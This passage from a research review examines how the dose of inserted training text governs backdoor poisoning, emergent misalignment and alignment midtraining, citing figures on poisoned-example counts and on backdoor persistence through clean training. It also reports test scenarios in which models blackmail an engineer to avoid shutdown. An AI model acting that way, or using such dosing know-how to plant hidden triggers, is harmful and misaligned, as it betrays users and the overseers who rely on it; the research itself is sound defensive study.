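In the first row, the student attributes 0.96 of the trait to the task and only 0.03 to the trigger. L is either 0.03 or 0.76 in the first three rows, although they all have the same count, and either 0.24 or 0.76 in the last two, although they have the same fraction. The second and third rows have the same count and the same fraction, yet L still differs between them because the kind of clean data differs. A full statement of the dose must therefore also include how much of the clean data contrasts with the inserted examples.

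Rearranging the formula gives the number of poisoned examples needed to reach L = 0.5 when q = 1. With fewer than 1,450 clean examples, no number is enough. With 2,000 clean examples it takes about 5,600 poisoned ones, with 10,000 about 1,760, and with 100,000 about 1,520. The requirement never falls below 1,500. In the model, α therefore starts negative and approaches 0 once contrast is plentiful.

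### How well the explanation fits

Measurements inside the network support the attribution story. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which the original model's internal state at one late layer moves when it is told to answer in German. They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the students along that direction. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone had moved 100 units on prompts with Michael's name and 51 on prompts with other names, and it didn't answer either kind in German. A student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones had moved 600 units on prompts with Michael's name, while on prompts with other names it had moved almost at right angles to the German direction.

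The formula is less accurate about where the peak falls. With q = 1 and a fixed training set, L peaks when half the examples are poisoned, but the German experiment peaked at 30% to 35%. A peak at 30% would need a q of about 0.18, which seems low for clean prompts so similar to the poisoned ones. In the persona experiment with Qwen3-8B, the highest rates came at fractions between 2% and 15%.

The formula also wrongly implies that poisoned examples alone never suffice. Without clean data, Gemma learned to answer Michael in German 26% of the time from 50,000 poisoned lists and every time from 200,000. Clean data still made the poison far more efficient. In training sets of 100,000 lists, Gemma answered in German 92% of the time in a single run when 2,500 lists were poisoned, and 76% of the time on average when all of them were. The formula also doesn't account for batches or the choice of optimiser.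 With plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimiser, Gemma never answered in German, although those runs may have trained too little.

### Why other poisoning experiments found a constant count

The regression model can account for the constant count that Souly and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Llama. Their data always contained as many contrasting examples (refusals without the trigger) as poisoned ones, and the rest of the data had a q near 0. With n_c = n_p and q = 1 for the contrasting examples, L depends on n_p alone, so the count is constant. Their result is therefore compatible with the German experiment.

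The same reasoning may apply to their pretraining runs. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, and even the smallest corpus contained billions of tokens of ordinary text without the trigger. If that text served as contrast, every run had plenty of it, so only the number of poisoned documents could limit learning. Nobody has tested this by removing the contrast from a pretraining corpus.

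Clean data can also affect where a behaviour appears without affecting whether the model learns it. In the 161 runs of *SilentCall*, the number of examples of a triggered behaviour determined whether the model learned it, and their ratio to clean examples determined whether the behaviour appeared only with its trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, a much larger model, which they fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. When an instruction made the questions resemble the coding tasks, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

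However, a behaviour can stay tied to its trigger without any clean data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on medical examples with the trigger gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. Adding benign data changed these figures only slightly.

The kind of clean data matters just as much when the aim is to prevent a side effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples of sound advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models then gave bad advice about users' private data in 12% to 31% of test cases, up from at most 2.4% before fine-tuning. Adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding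 50 examples about privacy returned the rate to its original level.

### Small models and low-rank adapters

Clarke and colleagues showed the effect only in two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and in the digit classifier. They fine-tuned the language models almost entirely with low-rank adapters instead of training all the parameters. Relying on adapters is a concern for subliminal learning because Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the transfer of animal preferences through number lists was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

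Clarke and colleagues got German answers from Gemma in all nine runs that trained every parameter, but the behaviour later vanished in six. The persona and misalignment experiments don't rely on subliminal learning, though they too used adapters. The digit classifier is the only case where training every parameter produced a stable effect.

The effect also depends on the poison being weak or ambiguous by itself. With a dataset of risky financial advice, 200 poisoned examples under an inoculation instruction were enough to make at least 44% of answers misaligned under that instruction, and the team found no case where the model needed clean data to learn the behaviour.

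Nobody has tested homeopathic learning in pretraining. In the nearest result, Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. More forum text made the models' output more toxic. But when the team adjusted the models' internal activations to suppress toxicity, the least toxic models were those trained on about 10% forum text rather than none. The amount of one kind of data can therefore change how a model responds to a later intervention. The experiment can't separate the effect of document count from that of corpus fraction, because both rose together.

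## Alignment documents and broad dispositions

Much of the evidence on how many alignment documents it takes to instill a broad disposition comes from Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models. Some of these models trained on 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents across pretraining and midtraining, which is 13,000 times the amount of inserted text that was enough to create the gibberish backdoor.

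The team had a language model write 2,671 two-option test questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, then generated about 2,800 documents for each question. These documents, which include news reports, research papers and film summaries, describe an AI system that faces a similar choice and takes the aligned action, and explain why it avoided the misaligned one. In a mirror-image set, the AI system takes the misaligned action. Another 1,503 test questions, drawn from textbook chapters, had no matching documents. The team also trained a model on text after a keyword filter had removed most mentions of AI.

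| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

These rates are from before post-training. The alignment documents helped just as much on questions they didn't cover, so the models had learned more than a list of answers. After both models went through the same post-training, which included 150,000 safety conversations, and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on alignment documents. Models trained on alignment documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks.

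It's less clear how broad the disposition is, because both sets of questions use the same two-option format and cover the same kinds of risk. On a personality questionnaire, the alignment documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed the five standard traits, such as agreeableness. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, and their error bars of 1 to 2 points reflect only differences in prompt wording.

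### Why equal doses had unequal effects

The alignment documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 points from a starting rate of 45%, while the same quantity of misalignment documents raised it by only 6 points. The percentage scale can't explain this gap, because a rate of 45% has more room to rise than to fall. The alignment documents cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of eight, while the misalignment documents raised them by a factor of 1.3.

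The text already on the web may explain part of this. Stories about AI systems behaving badly are common, and Tice and colleagues found few natural examples of AI systems behaving well. Suppose a corpus has 5 billion tokens about how AI systems behave when the stakes are high, and 80% of that text shows misbehaviour. Adding 5 billion tokens of misbehaviour would raise that share by 10 points, to 90%, while adding 5 billion tokens of good behaviour would lower it by 40 points, to 40%.

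This can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that no dose of misalignment documents would have a large effect. When the team inserted such documents only during midtraining, with a tenth of the tokens, the rate rose to 67%. The longer insertion evidently weakened their effect somehow. The model that had trained on misalignment documents from the start became much less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of these documents stayed at 1%. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their set-up and have no clear explanation.

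Ordinary writing about people may also favour the aligned option, since the model trained on almost no AI-related text still chose it 69% of the time. If so, alignment documents reinforce what the model learns from the rest of the corpus, while misalignment documents counteract it. The two sets may also not be full opposites, because a document about an AI system that deceives its developers often makes clear what the system should have done instead.

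The 45% baseline is somewhat doubtful because the ordinary model had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. This tendency therefore pulls the baseline towards 50%, and the model's real tendency to choose misaligned actions could be weaker than 45% suggests. If so, the alignment documents had somewhat less effect than the headline figures imply, and the misalignment documents had somewhat more.

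### The share within text about AI

At 1% of the corpus, alignment documents seem to be a small addition. But most of the corpus has nothing to do with AI. The team's filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, or about 46.5 billion tokens. Compared with that text alone, the 5 billion tokens of alignment documents are a much larger dose:

5 ÷ (46.5 + 5) = 9.7%

Even this figure is probably far too low, because the filter is very broad. Tice and colleagues designed it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of harmful AI or similar beings while removing less than 10% of the training data. It removed any document that contained a term such as "transformer" or "OpenAI", and any that mentioned a robot and also contained a word such as "dangerous". One flagged document was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking. Few of the flagged documents are likely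 to have described an AI system making a moral choice.

The relevant share depends on how much of the flagged text bears on such choices, which nobody has measured. The table below shows how strongly that amount affects the result.

| Part of the flagged text that is relevant | Relevant web text | Alignment documents as a share of all relevant text |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 46.5 billion tokens | 10% |
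| One tenth | 4.7 billion tokens | 52% |
| One hundredth | 0.5 billion tokens | 91% |

In another set of runs, the team added alignment documents to the filtered corpus. Their token count and share of the corpus stayed the same, but they now made up nearly all the text about AI. If opposing text matters, this should have made the documents more effective. Before post-training it did, and misaligned choices fell from 9% to 4%. After post-training, the advantage was gone or very small. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction), the rate was 16% with the filtered corpus and 13% with the unfiltered one.

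Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the opposing-data argument on a disposition, and it supports that argument only modestly. This is possibly because alignment documents already dominated the relevant text, as in the last row of the table, so removing the rest changed little. A production corpus of 22 trillion tokens with the same composition would have 44 times as much competing text, so the same 5 billion tokens might not produce a similar result there.

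### Early, late and last

Two further versions received the documents late in training. One got them only in midtraining, where they made up 1% of the tokens. The other went through ordinary pretraining and midtraining, then an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, half of it synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining text. Both versions used the same documents, about 500 million tokens, which is one eleventh of the full dose and about 0.09% of all the text each model trained on.

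The table gives misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents, before and after post-training. The post-trained models had no system prompt.

| Where the documents went | Synthetic tokens | With alignment documents | With misalignment documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 45%, then 35% | 45%, then 35% |
| Pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9%, then 13% | 51%, then 27% |
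| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6%, then 24% | 67%, then 45% |
| Extra final stage | 0.5 billion | 1%, then 15% | 74%, then 46% |

Before post-training, the smaller doses did better than the full one. The models in the second and third rows trained on the same documents during midtraining, so the 5 billion extra tokens in pretraining did not improve this score.

After post-training, the extra tokens seem to have helped. Without a system prompt, midtraining alone improved on the ordinary model by 11 points, about half the 22-point improvement from the full dose. With the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it gave about four fifths of the full dose's improvement. The extra final stage nearly matched the full dose in both cases. Tice and colleagues say that midtraining captures the majority of the benefit, which is right for most of the system prompts they tried but overstates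 the result for the models without one.

Midtraining and the final stage used the same alignment documents, so the document count can't explain the difference between them. The documents' fraction of all training text can't explain it either, because it was practically the same. The learning rate is an unlikely cause, since in both stages it fell from the same peak to zero along the same kind of curve. The documents' share of the stage did change, from 1% to 50%, and so did their recency. The average document came about 25 billion tokens before the end in midtraining, but only half a billion before the end in the final stage. The documents' share of AI-related text also rose. If the repeated text was typical of the midtraining mix, that share was over 90% in the final stage, compared with 11% to 13% in midtraining, by the same broad filter.

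Share and recency changed together, so these runs can't show which of them mattered. In the one-variable illustration of learning and forgetting, both affect how much of the inserted text still has an effect when training ends. Suppose that clean text erases most of an exposure's effect within about 10 billion tokens. A model with 1% alignment documents then retains the effect of roughly the last 100 million tokens of them, whether insertion began in pretraining or midtraining. The model with the extra stage retains the effect of nearly all 500 million.

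This would explain the alignment results before post-training and why most models reached their final rates early in midtraining. However, the models were first trained on multiple-choice questions in that stage, so they may have partly been learning the format. It also doesn't explain why 5.5 billion tokens of misalignment documents had less effect than the last 0.5 billion alone, or why the full dose of alignment documents held up better than midtraining alone. The early documents must have changed something that the test before post-training didn't detect.

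*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compares early and late insertion more cleanly because it kept the amount of inserted text the same. A language model wrote first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, in which the intended assistant reflects on a web page in light of a written set of values. The team put these comments into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, which added 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55%. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same comments only at the end.

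After identical post-training, only early insertion led to better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training text. Late insertion did make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers, at least as well as early insertion did. So for the same number of documents, concentrating them at the end of training weakened their effect on values. This contradicts what Tice and colleagues found before post-training but agrees with part of what they found after it. Tests on a base model probably overstate the effect of recent text, because later training has not yet weakened it.

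### When more tokens do less

Tice and colleagues also had 5,219 public-domain works of fiction rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI character. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained an AI companion. The team added the rewritten books, which came to 881 million tokens, during midtraining. The books were far less effective than the standard 500 million tokens of alignment documents.

The fiction dose was 1.8 times as large as the standard dose in tokens but much smaller in documents, since each book averaged about 169,000 tokens and the standard dose contained roughly 680,000 short documents. That doesn't make documents the right unit, because the two sets also differed in content. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and its AI character seldom has to decide whether to deceive its developers, while the standard documents are almost entirely about such decisions. A better unit might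 be the number of passages in which an AI system faces this kind of choice, but none of these studies has counted them.

A third set of 28,872 stories, with 346 million tokens, gave the good behaviour to a character with a newly invented name. With no competing text about that name, these stories should have taught the behaviour efficiently. When the team told the model that it was this character, it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. This is weak evidence, though, because the model had also trained on filtered text, and filtering alone lowers the rate of misaligned choices.

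### A dose sweep on a larger model

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested a variant of inoculation prompting at several doses. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model and used it in place of an instruction. They then midtrained the model on documents in which AI systems behave badly in a special mode marked by that token and behave well otherwise.

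Next, they fine-tuned the model on harmful advice about money, health and extreme sports, with the new token in its system prompt, and tested it without the token. After this fine-tuning, a model that had not been trained on the midtraining documents gave risky advice 49% of the time and misbehaved an average of 41% of the time on six broader tests.

For the sweep, the team trained nine models on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of these documents and kept the other settings fixed.

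| Inserted tokens | Risky advice | Misbehaviour on broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| 10 million | Little effect | Little effect |
| 300 million | 26% | 19% |
| 1.8 billion | 38% | 26% |

Every dose of 100 million tokens or more kept both rates well below those of the model without the documents. The best result came at 300 million tokens. On the broader tests, the rate then stayed about level up to 750 million tokens before it rose. Some of this variation is noise. An earlier model, trained on a different 300-million-token sample of the documents, had rates of 21% and 17%. The rise in risky advice from 26% to 38% is larger than the difference between the two 300-million-token runs, so it is probably real.

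O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the decline at high doses occurs because each document describes bad behaviour as well as restricting it to the special mode. Language models tend to learn a described behaviour more readily than the conditions or denials attached to it, so a model trained on enough of these documents might learn the bad behaviour more strongly than the restriction. The team hasn't tested this. If they are right, developers whose documents show only good behaviour need not expect the same decline.

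The results fit the share rule poorly. No other text contains the new token, just as none contains a backdoor trigger. Yet 10 million tokens, over 20 times the dose of the gibberish backdoor, had almost no effect. A lack of opposing text evidently doesn't make every lesson learnable from a small dose. Here the model has to learn a rule about when AI systems misbehave, and then apply it to how it generalises from a later stage of training. That is much harder than producing random characters after a fixed string.

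The new token didn't isolate the behaviour as well as the team had hoped, either. After fine-tuning, a system prompt that only resembled the earlier ones, such as one placing the assistant in "sandbox mode", raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to between 38% and 51%. The model had associated the behaviour with a range of similar prompts. Ordinary text about sandboxes and simulations may therefore belong to the same context, even though it never contains the token.

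Part of the benefit also did not depend on the documents being about safety. Documents describing harmless modes, such as one in which the AI relates every question to baking, still reduced misbehaviour on the broader tests by an average of 13 points, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. The gap was wider on risky advice, where the reductions were 9 points and about 32 points. The dose of alignment content is therefore only part of what the sweep measures.

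The settings that worked at 120 billion parameters did little for a model with 30 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion. The team had tuned the dose and the choice of documents only on the 120-billion-parameter model. The other two sizes may simply have needed a different dose.

### Much smaller doses, and one larger failure

Some projects have changed a model's dispositions with far less text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested the company's own Claude models in fictional scenarios that offer a reason to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems, followed by ordinary chat data, significantly reduced misbehaviour in these scenarios, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

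Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to a set of documents about the company's written principles for Claude reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone. With a large set of both kinds, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues expect larger sets to do better still. Their smaller sets also differed somewhat in content, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dose.

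Their experiments with chat transcripts show how much data quality can matter at a fixed dose. Training on 30 million tokens in which the assistant resisted temptations much like those in the test lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and 85 million tokens of such data lowered it to about 1%. A different dataset, in which users ask for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, achieved the same with 3 million tokens. But the rate was 19% when the team skipped the dataset's last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles better.

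In one scenario from the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Even after training on documents about the principles, models described Claude's beliefs differently from their own. Documents about a named assistant may therefore have fewer competing tokens to overcome, but part of what they teach can remain tied to that name.

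In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach a model compassion for animals, a value that other alignment training rarely covers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents containing 5.12 million tokens, and it scored 77% on a 26-question test about animal welfare. A model trained on a similar number of questions and answers scored 40%, but only 0.19 million of their tokens counted towards its training. The comparison therefore can't show whether documents were more effective because of their format or because they supplied 27 times as many tokens.

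Two of their other comparisons kept the number of documents roughly the same. In one, documents saying that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals raised the score more than documents that recommended animal welfare without mentioning AI. In the other, three language models wrote documents from the same template, and the resulting scores ranged from 37% to 47%. Documents about animal welfare gave a score only 11 points higher than documents about urban density, so which model writes the documents can matter nearly as much as their subject, although these were single runs.

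The least encouraging result involved a large dose and appeared in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in. They trained a second copy on the same quantity of misalignment documents and gave a third copy neither kind, then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects.

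On the multiple-choice questions of Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked as expected, with smaller differences than in the original study. In more realistic chats, the models trained on either kind of document behaved as well as or better than the model trained on neither, and the misalignment documents often worked as well as the alignment documents. The three models had similar average scores when acting as agents. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may simply make alignment more prominent to the model, which would help explain why misalignment documents had so little harmful effect in the original study.

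The next table compares these doses with the 420,000 tokens that planted the gibberish backdoor.

| Study | Inserted tokens | Multiple of the backdoor's dose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining only | 500 million | 1,200 | Large on multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | 340 million | 810 | Only on tests close to the documents |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 100 million | 240 | Clear on most broader tests |
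| Kutasov and colleagues, stories | 14 million | 33 | Significant in fictional agent scenarios |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5 million | 12 | Large on animal-welfare questions |

The doses vary by a factor of 100, and the larger ones didn't produce broader effects. OpenAI used 24 times as many tokens as Kutasov and colleagues used in their first story experiment, but saw no average change in agents. The inserted text made up all of OpenAI's midtraining stage, so a low share of that stage can't explain the result. The documents, models, tests and later training also differed, and any of these differences could explain it. OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but that is unlikely to be the explanation on its own, because smaller doses worked in other experiments.

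None of these figures is a minimum. Only the sweep by O'Brien and colleagues included a dose too small to work. The two smallest doses were also used in short training runs on existing models, with little or no clean text between the documents, so they are weak evidence of how much text would be needed in pretraining.

### Corpus size is still untested

None of the studies covered here varies the number of alignment documents and the size of the corpus separately, so the dose exponent α for a broad disposition is unknown. Tice and colleagues list this among their open questions, asking whether a fixed quantity of data would be enough for larger models.

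The closest designs each leave something out. O'Brien and colleagues varied the dose on one model and separately tried one set-up on three model sizes, but they did not hold the dose fixed while varying the amount of clean text. Minder and colleagues compared a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens with one with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. On the moral dilemmas, the advantage of early over late insertion grew from about 4 points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger one, but either the longer run or the larger model could explain the increase.

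Removing most AI-related text halved the rate of misaligned choices before post-training, which is some indirect evidence that competing text weakens alignment documents and that α is above 0. The effect was small for such a drastic change, so α could still be well below 1 at that scale. If the effect of late documents depends on their share of the final stages, the relevant corpus size is that of those stages. Midtraining in *K2-Horizon* was about an eighth the size of pretraining, so a 1% share of it would take about an eighth as much text.

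## What later training removes

Most of the experiments so far measured a behaviour soon after the model learned it. Models usually train on a lot of other text before release, so a dose large enough to teach a behaviour may be too small to make it last. How much larger the dose needs to be depends on how much training follows and whether any of it teaches the opposite.

In the one-variable illustration, K clean steps multiply a displacement by e^(−ηhK). If ηh is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 clean steps leave 37% of the displacement and 50,000 leave 0.7%. No realistic increase in dose could make up for a loss that large. In the few tests that exist, backdoors have faded more slowly than this.

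### Backdoors under clean training

Souly and colleagues tracked their German-switching backdoor in Pythia through at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. They compared three insertion schedules, each of which had brought attack success close to 100%. Success then fell slowly under all three, at different speeds. Under one schedule, it fell faster at first than under another, but was higher after 3,000 steps. Similar success rates at the end of poisoning therefore didn't guarantee that the backdoor would persist equally well. With only three schedules to compare, the team drew no conclusion about what caused the difference.

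In another test, they trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its original schedule, then finished the schedule on clean text. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so if it dropped 10 points between steps 10 and 100, it would drop another 10 by step 1,000. A backdoor should decay this way if it uses many directions with very different curvatures, because clean training would reset the steep ones almost at once and hardly move the flat ones. Nobody has tested that explanation on a backdoor.

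Just after poisoning, the model also responded to some strings that resembled the trigger. Training on clean data quickly removed these false responses, while the response to the real trigger lasted longer. The backdoor became weaker but more precise and harder to notice.

Both tests were short. A thousand Pythia steps come to about 2 billion tokens, or 0.3 tokens for each of the model's 6.9 billion parameters. In the second test, the learning rate was also near its minimum, which slows forgetting as well as learning.

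Longer clean training can remove a backdoor almost completely. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought attack success close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used. When they shuffled the poisoned examples through the data instead, a dataset of 100,000 examples barely weakened the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning therefore stays constant only if they keep appearing until the end.

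Training removes a behaviour much faster if it opposes that behaviour directly. To imitate safety training, the team fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut attack success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples over 250 steps cut it almost to zero, with or without general instruction tuning beforehand. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger, because they taught the model not to answer in German at all.

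Souly and colleagues conclude in an appendix that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training, but they say in the main text that they have not assessed persistence through realistic post-training. The more cautious statement is better, because a real developer doesn't know which hidden behaviour to train against. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived ordinary post-training, which did not target it.

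### What overtrained models forget

When a document appears early in pretraining, most of the clean training that follows it is the rest of pretraining. The best evidence of how much this training removes comes from test questions that leak into training data. Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on leaked questions with its accuracy on similar unseen ones. The difference measures how much of the leaked text the model has retained.

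Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven benchmarks into web text, repeating each question between 4 and 144 times. On a fixed corpus of 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 in one with 1.6 billion. Training on more clean data reduced the gain. With 12 copies, the smaller model gained 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data and nothing measurable at 15 times the optimal amount.

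Both effects are large, but they partly cancel when model and corpus grow together. In the Chinchilla-optimal runs, four copies gave gains of 6, 11, 16 and 16 points as the models grew from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Someone who saw results from only the two largest models might conclude that a constant count has a constant effect and that clean data doesn't matter. This is the confound between α and γ, although here separate experiments show both effects.

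To measure forgetting, the team inserted all the copies early in a long run of the smallest model. After one further Chinchilla-optimal quantity of clean data (2.5 billion tokens for this model), every level of repetition still raised accuracy. After five such quantities, even 144 copies made no difference, provided the clean text was new. Some of the effect remained when the model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens. Copies spread evenly through training had more effect than copies clustered near the beginning or the end, so spacing seems to help a model retain them.

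This older result comes from a small model, but Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the contamination test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. The next table compares their model with the most similar one from the earlier study. In both, the copies were spread throughout training.

| Copies of each question | About 20 tokens per parameter | About 140 tokens per parameter |
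|---|---|---|
| 4 | +16 points | +1 point |
| 144 | +43 points | +19 points |

A model trained on seven times as much data per parameter would need far more than four copies to gain 16 points, and probably not many fewer than 144. This suggests that α is at least 1 for this outcome, although the two models also differed in architecture and training text. The 144 copies still had an effect because some of them came late in the run.

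Weight decay is part of the cause. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. After T steps, the direct contribution of an earlier update has shrunk to about e^(−ηλT) of its original size. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the one-variable illustration, weight decay adds λ to the curvature h, so even a behaviour that no other text opposes will fade unless something renews it.

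At all four weight-decay settings Bordt and colleagues tried, the model forgot leaked questions faster than this formula implies. If the same holds for larger models, the formula gives an upper limit on how long they remember training data. By that reasoning, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is only a heuristic, because early data also affects the course of later training.

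The team also continued training OLMo-7B from a checkpoint. Four copies of each question raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, and 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. A version with about 1.2 billion parameters forgot along the same curve, but 5.9 times faster in tokens, matching the ratio of the two parameter counts. The number of tokens a model takes to forget thus seems proportional to its size.

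If so, later training should be measured in tokens per parameter. The table, which is the author's own extrapolation, assumes as a rough approximation that a model retains only exposures from its last 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. It shows how many evenly spread documents would leave 250 within that window.

| Training run | Tokens per parameter | Part of the run retained | Documents needed |
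|---|---|---|---|
| Most heavily trained model of Souly and colleagues | 40 | All | 250 |
| 32 billion parameters, 22 trillion tokens | 690 | 15% | 1,700 |
| 7 billion parameters, 22 trillion tokens | 3,100 | 3% | 7,900 |

Every run in the 250-document study falls within the window, so the constant count in those runs does not rule out a count that grows in proportion to the corpus once a model is heavily overtrained. Even then, the required count would be the same at every model size for a fixed number of tokens per parameter.

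The window of 100 tokens per parameter could be far too long or too short for a backdoor, since Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings and other unusual text at a different rate from benchmark questions. The cut-off isn't sharp either, since the 8-billion-parameter model of Wei and colleagues memorised less at 63 tokens per parameter than at 13. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted a backdoor that made models leak their prompts, and it still worked in a model with 179 million parameters. But poison made up about 0.1% of the corpus throughout, so the result is little evidence about backdoors planted with a few hundred documents.

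Testing only the finished model can miss how much it has forgotten. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers inserted single copies of documents at different points in the training of OLMo 2 models. At the end of training, early and late documents were about equally detectable. But checkpoints during training showed that each document's trace jumped after the model trained on it, then decayed to between 21% and 82% of its peak. Late documents had less time to fade, but the learning rate was lower when the model trained on them, so they left a weaker initial trace. These two effects happened to cancel under that learning-rate schedule, but another schedule could favour early or late documents.

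Larger models seem to forget training data too. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as models get larger, overtraining on fresh data reduces the benefit of leaked mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on similar problems also made models forget the leaked ones, and in small, heavily contaminated models this forgetting outweighed the gains from the new examples.

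### Why fine-tuning removes one behaviour and not another

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on the same clean chat and safety data. The table shows the shift towards the promoted brand, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | Retained at 0.1% |
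|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

After fine-tuning, the largest model retained a shift of 2.3 points at the lowest dose and 2.6 points at a dose a hundred times higher. The shift followed the number of inserted tokens fairly closely before fine-tuning, but neither count nor fraction predicted it afterwards. At 0.1%, the largest model trained on 20 times as many inserted tokens as the smallest but retained about a third of the shift. The remaining shifts in the two largest models are so small that one or two test questions could account for the differences between doses.

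Experiments by Hu and colleagues in October 2026 suggest the opposite effect of model size. With the same corpus and dose, the planted behaviour survived clean post-training much better at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. It survived much less well when the poisoned fraction dropped below 0.1%, though the team had only single runs at those lower doses. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training.

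Differences in pretraining could explain part of the disagreement. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter. The other study trained every model on 100 billion tokens, or 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. If forgetting depends on that ratio, the small model may have lost much of the behaviour before post-training began. Part of the larger model's advantage would then come from forgetting less during pretraining.

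The two teams also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers, while Hu and colleagues counted a success if any of 32 attempts produced the behaviour. If every prompt had the same chance of success per attempt, a behaviour that appeared in 0.4% of attempts would score 12% on the 32-attempt test, and one that appeared in 8% would score 93%. A planted behaviour can therefore be rare after post-training and still score highly on that test. The choice of measure affects how strong the surviving behaviour looks, but it doesn't reverse the trend with size.

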